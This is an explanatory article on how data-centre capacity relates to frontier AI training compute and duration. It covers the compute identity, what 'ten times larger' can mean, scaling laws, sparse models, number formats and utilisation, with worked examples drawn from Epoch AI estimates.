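# Data-centre growth and the timing of frontier AI models: how long training takes and what capacity claims mean

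## Computing speed and total computation: why a cluster's capacity needs a time

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Developers train them by running a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres. Companies have built ever larger data centres to supply this computation.

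Announcements of new data centres often include a claim that the site can train a model ten or a hundred times larger than today's. Forecasters and policymakers treat these claims as hints about when larger models will arrive. The claims are incomplete without a training time, because training a model takes a certain total amount of computation, and how much a data centre delivers depends on both its speed and how long the developer keeps the run going.

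### What a training run consists of

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Each training step takes a batch of tokens, measures how wrong the predictions were and adjusts the parameters once to make the right tokens more likely. A later phase, reinforcement learning (RL), gives the model tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs and adjusts the parameters according to how well it did.

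The computation involved in training a model is nearly all addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. By the usual convention, which Epoch AI follows, the total includes the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it.

A model's design and the amount of text it processes in training are enough for a good estimate of that total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, about two to process the token and about four to work out the corrections. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts. The guide applies a more detailed count to the original Transformer, the 2017 Google model from which today's language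 models descend. Google trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. At a little under a billion FLOP per token, the total is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released seven years later with 405 billion parameters, took about five million times as much.

Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. A chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. A cluster is a set of such chips networked closely enough to work together on one training run.

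No cluster sustains its peak rate. Chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and hardware sometimes fails, forcing the run to return to a saved copy. Overall utilisation is the share of the peak that contributes to lasting progress. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%, and the arithmetic below uses 40% as a round figure.

### The compute identity

Four quantities fix the training compute of a run:

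**training compute = number of chips × peak rate × overall utilisation × duration**

A cluster's effective speed, in FLOP/s, is the number of chips multiplied by the peak rate per chip and the utilisation. Multiplying that speed by the duration in seconds gives the total computation in FLOP.

Outside analysts use the identity to estimate training computation that developers have not published. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one of its 2020 image models, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. A V100-day is one day of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplies the 2,500 days by the V100's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 30% and the 86,400 seconds in a day to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

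Computing speed relates to total computation as watts relate to watt-hours. A kettle's wattage is the rate at which it draws energy, so to work out how much energy it has used, you also need to know how long it was on. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train Grok 4. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 102 days to accumulate those chip-hours, at an average draw of about 126 megawatts. If a cluster of 200,000 lost no efficiency by being larger, it would need 51 days at twice the power, for the same total energy and training compute.

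Many writers use "FLOPs" for total computation and "FLOPS" for speed, which makes the two easy to confuse. Even with clearer notation, it is easy to mistake a total for a speed. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-180B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Amazon published Titan, trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These totals are similar, but Epoch AI's table of training times lists 180 days for Falcon and 48 for Titan, so Amazon's run did nearly five times as much computation per day.

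### One cluster, three answers

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% overall utilisation, delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Length of the run | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 |
| 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 |
| 365 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 60 |

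The same machine can support a training run with 5, 16 or 60 times the compute of GPT-4's, depending on how long the run lasts. An announcement could truthfully use any of the three numbers. The year-long run would be an odd choice for a developer with competitors, but the hardware allows it.

Transformer's newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases. The example cluster would take about 290 days to supply that much computation.

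Some published capacity figures state the period they cover. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. A reader can check these figures against each other and convert them to any other period. Both figures count separate runs. A single run 70 times the size of GPT-4's would be harder, because all the chips in a single run have to keep exchanging results.

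An Epoch AI study of the limits to growth by 2030 estimated that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that runs last between two and nine months. On identical hardware, a nine-month run receives 4.5 times as much computation as a two-month run, so quoting the top of that range without the assumed duration leaves out a large part of the reason it is so high.

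### The ratio form

Most claims compare a new cluster with an old one, and for those the identity has a shorter form that needs no chip counts. Write C for training compute, S for the cluster's effective speed and T for duration. Then C = S × T, so T = C / S. Dividing the equation for the new run by the equation for the old one gives:

**new duration ÷ old duration = growth in training compute ÷ growth in cluster speed**

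Suppose a developer replaces its cluster with one ten times faster. Training the same model again takes the same total compute, so the run finishes in a tenth of the time. If the developer keeps the original duration, it can put ten times the compute into a new model. It can also split the gain, for instance by training a model with five times the compute in half the time. It cannot train a model with ten times the compute in a tenth of the time.

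A training run claimed to be "a hundred times larger" would take ten times as long on a cluster ten times faster. GPT-4's training took an estimated 95 days, so the larger run would take 950 days, or more than two and a half years.

Dividing a past run's total compute by its duration gives its effective speed. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's table of training times, training compute grew about 17-fold between GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025), while training time fell only from 95 days to 90. Effective speed must therefore have grown nearly 18-fold. xAI used almost all of the extra speed to train a larger model rather than to shorten the run.

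Speed in this formula means effective speed, which accounts for utilisation. A cluster with ten times as many chips is ten times faster only if each chip stays as busy as before.

### How much computation frontier models have taken

The figures below come from Epoch AI, and the one for Grok 4 is from Epoch AI's later summary of findings. The last column uses the identity to show how long the example cluster of 100,000 H100s would take to do the same amount of computation.

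| Model | Year | Estimated training compute | Days on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 43 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 |

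These are outside estimates, and their reliability varies considerably. Llama's is the most reliable because it is calculated from the model's parameter count and the size of its training data. Epoch AI bases its Claude Opus 4 estimate on the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Grok 3 figure in this list, 4.6 × 10²⁶, is about a third higher than the 3.5 × 10²⁶ in the table of training times. The two Grok 4 figures are also hard to reconcile. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million H100-hours could yield at most about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of around 56%, above the usual range. Epoch AI warns that both numbers are based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

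The uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute matters most here because so many claims use it as the unit. OpenAI never published the figure, so Epoch AI estimated it from second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration. Epoch's list marks the estimate "low-precision", but its guide cites GPT-4 as an example of the weaker label "speculative", which allows an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that range would run from about twice the compute of GPT-3, a 2020 model, to more than that of Grok 4. The true uncertainty is probably much narrower, but "16 times GPT-4" is still imprecise. This does not affect comparisons between durations, because a given cluster does twelve times as much computation in a year as in a month, however much GPT-4 took.

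Analysts sometimes use benchmark scores to infer the training compute of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which spend extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Its list therefore includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without training-compute estimates.

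The leading closed models of 2026 pose the same difficulty. Epoch AI's recent publications appear to contain no estimate of training compute for any of them. Its September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. One of the ten *Data Insights* entries dated from mid-September to mid-November compares GPT-6 Astra with its rivals on benchmarks, but none gives a training compute figure for a 2026 model.

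OpenAI has disclosed one of the four quantities for Astra, the number of chips. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came from OpenAI's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same chip count in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but declined to discuss internal details. The chips are Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them deliver 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which makes 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days and 8.6 × 10²⁶ in 100. On those assumptions, Astra took more computation than Grok 4 only if its run lasted longer than about 58 days.

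Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since spoken of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. With 400,000 of the same chips at the same utilisation, OpenAI could repeat Astra's run in a quarter of the time, or do four times as much computation in the same time.

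## What it means for a model to be ten times larger

Calculating training time from the compute identity requires knowing how much computation the promised model needs, which is rarely clear from "ten times larger." The speaker may mean ten times the parameters. When Transformer described earlier GPT releases as roughly a hundred times larger than their predecessors, it was referring to training compute. Others mean effective compute, which also counts efficiency gains from better algorithms and data, and some mean only that the cluster is ten times larger.

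### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token links a model's size to its training compute:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Active parameters are the ones that process a given token, which means all of the parameters in a dense model and a fraction of them in a sparse one. Under the rule, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the example cluster of 100,000 H100s would supply in 2.6 days. The table shows what the model's developer could mean by calling a successor "ten times larger".

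| What grows tenfold | Training compute of the successor | Days on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, with 100 billion still active and the same data | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 |
| Effective compute, after a year in which efficiency tripled | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 |
| Active parameters, with the same data | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 |
| Training compute | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 |
| Active parameters and data | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 260 |

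The table has no row for a cluster ten times larger because the size of a cluster alone doesn't determine the total computation used in training. Cluster size is also ambiguous, since it can mean the number of chips or their combined speed. Transformer cites leaked figures that put GPT-4's training on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, so the 100,000 Blackwell chips behind GPT-6 Astra are about four times as many. But each Blackwell chip has roughly eight times the peak speed of an A100, so the newer cluster's combined peak speed is about thirty times as high.

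### Why data grows with the model

Until 2022, developers came close to multiplying the parameters by ten and leaving the data alone, which would be an odd choice today. In a 2020 study, Kaplan and others had advised putting most of any extra compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, they recommended using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, regardless of their size.

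In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested that advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes with each. A model too small for its budget lacks the capacity to benefit from all the text, and one too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough text. The best size lies in between, and the researchers tracked how it changed as the budget grew.

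Another of their methods fitted a formula to the results, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

Loss measures the model's error in predicting text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For a fixed amount of training compute C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

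The three methods give exponents for parameters of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At 0.50, ten times the compute corresponds to about 3.2 times the parameters (the square root of ten) and 3.2 times the tokens. The lowest exponent gives 2.9 times the parameters. A model with ten times the parameters needs about a hundred times the compute, as in the last row of the table.

To check the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

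Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Later research supports the square-root rule more strongly than the number 20. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that the optimal model size grows as the square root of compute in two collections of training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups also found that parameters and data should grow roughly equally, although one found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

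The best ratio also depends on the formula that researchers fit. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compared two formulas and found that their optimal model sizes agree over only a small range of compute. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) object that Hoffmann's formula treats the effects of size and data as independent. They raise the sum of the two shrinking terms to a fitted power, which lets size and data interact, and report prediction errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller. At frontier scale, the two formulas give optimal tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of a hundred. The main grids of training runs in *Skaling* stop at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute, so applying either formula at frontier scale means extrapolating far beyond those runs.

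### Training small models for longer

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the 2022 rule prescribes. The 100-billion-parameter example is such a model, trained on 150 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model of about 270 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens.

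Released models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the usual rule recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 7B with 2 trillion tokens and Google's Gemma 2 9B with 8 trillion. That is about 290 and 890 tokens per parameter, or 14 and 44 times the usual rule. (The paper presents 290 and 889 as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are the ratios themselves.) The paper argues that this overtraining is worthwhile when the developer plans to generate many answers to each question. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast article, Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. Developers publish too little for outsiders to check that figure.

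Even if a capacity claim is true, a tenfold increase in training compute does not determine the model's size. The developer could keep the same number of parameters and use ten times the data, follow the square-root rule and increase both about 3.2 times, or put nearly all the extra compute into more parameters. Training takes the same time in each case if utilisation stays the same.

### Sparse models and headlines in trillions

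The most widely quoted measure of a model's size is its total number of parameters, but in sparse models this number has little to do with training time. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, contains many small networks called experts in each of its sparse layers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few, perhaps 4 out of 128. Other tokens go to other experts, so a training batch can use them all, but each token is processed only by its chosen experts and the parts of the model that every token passes through.

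*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes a family of small test models whose total parameters range from 81.8 million to 764.6 million. Each has 81.8 million active parameters and trains on 1.6 billion tokens. By the rule, they all need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, although the largest has more than nine times as many total parameters as the smallest.

The same gap exists at full scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and that it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, with less than half the parameters, took nearly 13 times as much computation. The example cluster could pretrain Kimi K2 in less than a day.

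Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters and says that Kimi models have "set the upper bound of open-model sizes" for most of the past year. NVIDIA (2026) lists K3's active parameters as 104 billion. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, pretraining would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of Llama's figure. Doubling the tokens would have doubled the compute.

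Developers add inactive parameters because these parameters improve the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of two DeepSeek models does significantly better on tests of knowledge, and attributes this to its higher parameter count. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, sparser models reach a lower loss, and that the best ones have more total parameters, fewer active parameters and more training tokens.

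Extra total parameters may still lengthen a run indirectly, by raising the amount of data the model needs. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, says that the data needs of sparse models grow with total parameters rather than active ones. Sparse models also overfit more to repeated data, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, so repeating the available text is a poor way to meet that need. A developer that multiplies total parameters by ten may therefore also want more fresh tokens, which the rule does count.

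### Memory as a separate limit

Experts that sit idle for one token still take up memory, because the next token may need them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a sparse model that uses 13 billion parameters per token but must keep all 47 billion in memory.

Training a model takes more memory than using it, because the chips also store corrections and running averages for each parameter. A common total is about 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 takes 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 32 billion parameters would need the same computation per token as Kimi K2 but could fit on seven H100s.

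Memory therefore sets the minimum number of chips, and their speed determines how long training takes. At 40% utilisation, 200 H100s, which have barely enough memory for a trillion parameters, would need about 430 days to do Kimi K2's pretraining. An announcement that a machine "can train a trillion-parameter model" may mean only that the model fits in its memory.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has far more memory in total than any current model requires. Large models are still difficult to train because the chips that share one copy must constantly exchange data, and spreading the copy over more chips adds to that traffic. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured the effect at Amazon. When they counted only FLOP, their fitted formula always predicted the lowest loss for the sparsest model in their range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive for any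 one token. They then set a realistic budget of four servers with Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Beyond 96% sparsity, the hardware ran too inefficiently to complete the planned computation, and a less sparse model had a lower predicted loss.

### Reinforcement learning adds compute without adding parameters

The rule above covers pretraining. In RL, generating attempts at a task takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from them takes about six more. The published count of pretraining data excludes these tokens, so a compute total based on that count is too low.

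RL can also produce a new flagship model with no more parameters than the last. SemiAnalysis, an industry research newsletter, says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got its gains from later training alone. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of this later training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

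A speaker can thus claim a tenfold increase in RL compute when total training compute has grown much less. Suppose the model in the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP example also used 9 × 10²³ FLOP for RL. Using ten times as much RL compute on the same base would bring the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.8 times the original total. If RL already made up half the total, the same tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

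### Effective compute

Better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with less computation. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If methods have become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2.7 × 10²⁵ in last year's terms. A developer that raised its actual compute by a factor of 3.3 could then claim a model "ten times larger".

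*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If K2 is the predecessor and both models were trained on the same number of tokens, K3 is 2.8 times larger by total parameters, 3.3 times by training compute and about 8 times by effective compute, which includes the claimed efficiency gain.

Estimates of the usual yearly gain vary enormously, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Patel and Han retrained small models with each year's public methods and datasets. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated to larger compute budgets. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a rate for fixed data and model size. Other researchers use records of released models. *A Rosetta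 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to the released models' benchmark scores. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel and Han) | 1.57× | Pretraining, 2019–2025, runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
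| Gundlach | about 1.6× | Fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1× | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | Pretraining, past models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4–8×, depending on the method and model family | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's personal guess, 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | All training, including RL |
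| MIRI | about 60× | Catching up with earlier models |

If methods improve by 1.6× a year, a developer would need about five years to gain a factor of ten from methods alone. At the rate Ho guesses, it would take one year. A model that is "ten times larger" in this sense would require no new hardware.

Estimates from released models rest on few data points and can be badly wrong. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Ho's own earlier model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that if this assumption is false, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

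Some improvements also help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the main design for language models before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute budgets, even without new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that an analyst could mistake this for a steady flow of new inventions. A series of ever larger sparse Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but zero when measured against dense Transformers, because its advantage over them is a constant factor of two.

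These experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so the exact figures at frontier scale are doubtful. Even if the figures were precise, a claim about effective compute would still need to name the method it uses for comparison, as well as a date. A developer also cannot simply multiply the gains from separate improvements. In the same study, changes that should together have given a gain of 21.7 times gave 7.9 times.

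Much of the gain comes from data rather than algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better datasets produced a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less than small ones. They also think efficiency is a poor measure of many model improvements, whose main value was to make very large runs possible.

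*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3× a year, the same as Ho's 2024 figure, but it measures the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that most of that saving comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can also make training look very efficient, because the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model with much less compute but, as Ho notes, not to get a more capable model from the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

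## How much useful work a cluster delivers: chip generation, number format and utilisation

The example cluster's speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is based on the assumptions that its 100,000 H100s compute in 16-bit numbers and that 40% of their peak rate goes into training progress that isn't later lost. Chipmakers now advertise speeds for 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, where the same chip has a far higher peak. Reported utilisation has ranged from about a tenth of the peak to more than half. Changing either assumption can change the predicted length of a training run by a factor of four or more.

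### Peak rates and number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits give two or three significant decimal digits. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, so the chip has to round every number to one of a few values such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Circuits that multiply numbers with fewer bits are smaller and need less data from memory, so a chip usually does about twice as many multiplications per second each time the number of bits halves.

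The table gives peak rates per chip in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All are dense rates, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.31 | none | none |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nvidia Rubin, per GPU | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2.3 | 4.6 | none listed |
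| Google TPU 8t | not published | not published | 12.6 |

Several of these numbers are half of those on the manufacturer's page. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet for the chip, the starred rates are "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity here is a hardware feature that lets the chip skip zeros and finish in half the time if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Almost none of the parameters are zero during ordinary training, so the chip can't reach the doubled rate. This feature is unrelated to sparse models, whose active experts do ordinary dense arithmetic.

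The figures for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, need more careful reading. For a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA gives two rates at 4 bits, 1,440 and 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only one at 8 bits (720) and one at 16 (360). The wiki entry *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* labels the single figures as sparse and halves them, which gives the table's 5 and 2.5 per GPU. According to NVIDIA, the GB300 rack has the same 8-bit and 16-bit figures and a higher dense rate at 4 bits. But another NVIDIA page on the GB300 labels the 8-bit figure "without sparsity", which would double the dense rate. That label is probably a mistake, because it doesn't fit the pattern of the GB200's figures, and relying on it would halve the predicted training time.

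Quoted rates can also mislead when they cover more than one GPU. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so its rate with sparsity is four times the dense rate of one GPU.

Google also reports peak throughput in different number formats for different generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives 16-bit and 8-bit peaks for the seventh generation. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give only a 4-bit peak for the eighth-generation training chip in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. They add that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix unit, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits.

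Google's headline comparison depends on this change of format. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a pod of the new chips has nearly three times the compute performance of a pod of the previous generation. The new pod has 9,600 chips and delivers 121 exaflops at 4 bits (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and delivers about 42.5 exaflops at 8 bits. The ratio is 2.8, but it would be about 1.4 if both pods were measured at 8 bits. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* notes that a system with 100 petaflops in a longer format is more powerful than one with 100 petaflops at 8 bits.

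The gap is widest for Nvidia's Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026. Nvidia gives four rates for the same 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. The last column shows how long the site would take to match Grok 4's training computation, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if it could sustain 40% utilisation in every format.

| Rate quoted for the site | Exaflops | Days for Grok 4's training compute |
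|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity | 2,000 | 7 |
| 4-bit dense | 1,400 | 10 |
| 8-bit dense | 700 | 21 |
| 16-bit dense | 160 | 90 |

The operator could advertise this as a two-zettaflop site (a zettaflop is 1,000 exaflops), although its 16-bit speed is less than a twelfth of that. Counts in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips to H100s by peak rate, also depend on the number format. One Rubin GPU equals four H100s at 16 bits and almost nine at 8 bits.

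### The formats that large runs use

Which row of that table applies depends on the number format the developer trains in. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits and kept the parts most sensitive to rounding, such as normalisation and the router, in longer formats. In 2025 Meta also used 8-bit training, for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters.

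Moonshot AI still did the arithmetic for Kimi K2 in 16 bits because its early tests suggested that 8-bit arithmetic might lower the model's quality. It used 8 bits only to store some intermediate results, which saved memory.

Public evidence for 4-bit training comes mostly from Nvidia, which has an interest in the result. In 2025 its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. They used a shared scaling factor for each block of 16 numbers and kept some layers in formats with more bits. Nvidia then used 4-bit pretraining for Nemotron 3 Super (2026), which has 12 billion active parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that run took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 0.5% of Grok 4's total.

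Even a training run described as 4-bit uses other number formats for some calculations. ServeTheHome, a hardware publication, reported from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that not all functions suit 4-bit numbers, so Google's new TPU has to handle mixed-precision training efficiently. The time for such a run therefore falls between the time calculated for 4-bit and the time calculated for 8-bit or 16-bit.

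OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say which number formats they use for their leading models. 8-bit is a reasonable guess for a frontier run on Blackwell or Rubin chips. A forecast of training time should use the dense 4-bit peak only if there is some evidence that the developer trains in 4-bit, and should never use the sparse 4-bit peak.

### From peak rate to useful work

Two separate losses lie between the peak rate and the progress of a run. The first concerns speed while the run is going, and the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

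**MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)**

The numerator of MFU counts only the arithmetic the model itself requires. If the example cluster trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters at 67 million tokens per second, it does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s out of a peak of 10²⁰, so its MFU is 40%.

Training runs also lose time. Goodput is the share of calendar time in which a run makes progress that the developer keeps. Overall utilisation is MFU multiplied by goodput, so an MFU of 41% and a goodput of 90% give 37%.

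Communication between chips is a major cause of lower MFU, and it grows with the size of the cluster. Memory traffic also lowers MFU, even within one chip. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it can read only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory, or about 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit numbers. It must therefore use each number roughly 590 times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Multiplying large matrices allows that much reuse, but other steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, do only a few operations per number and leave most of the circuits idle.

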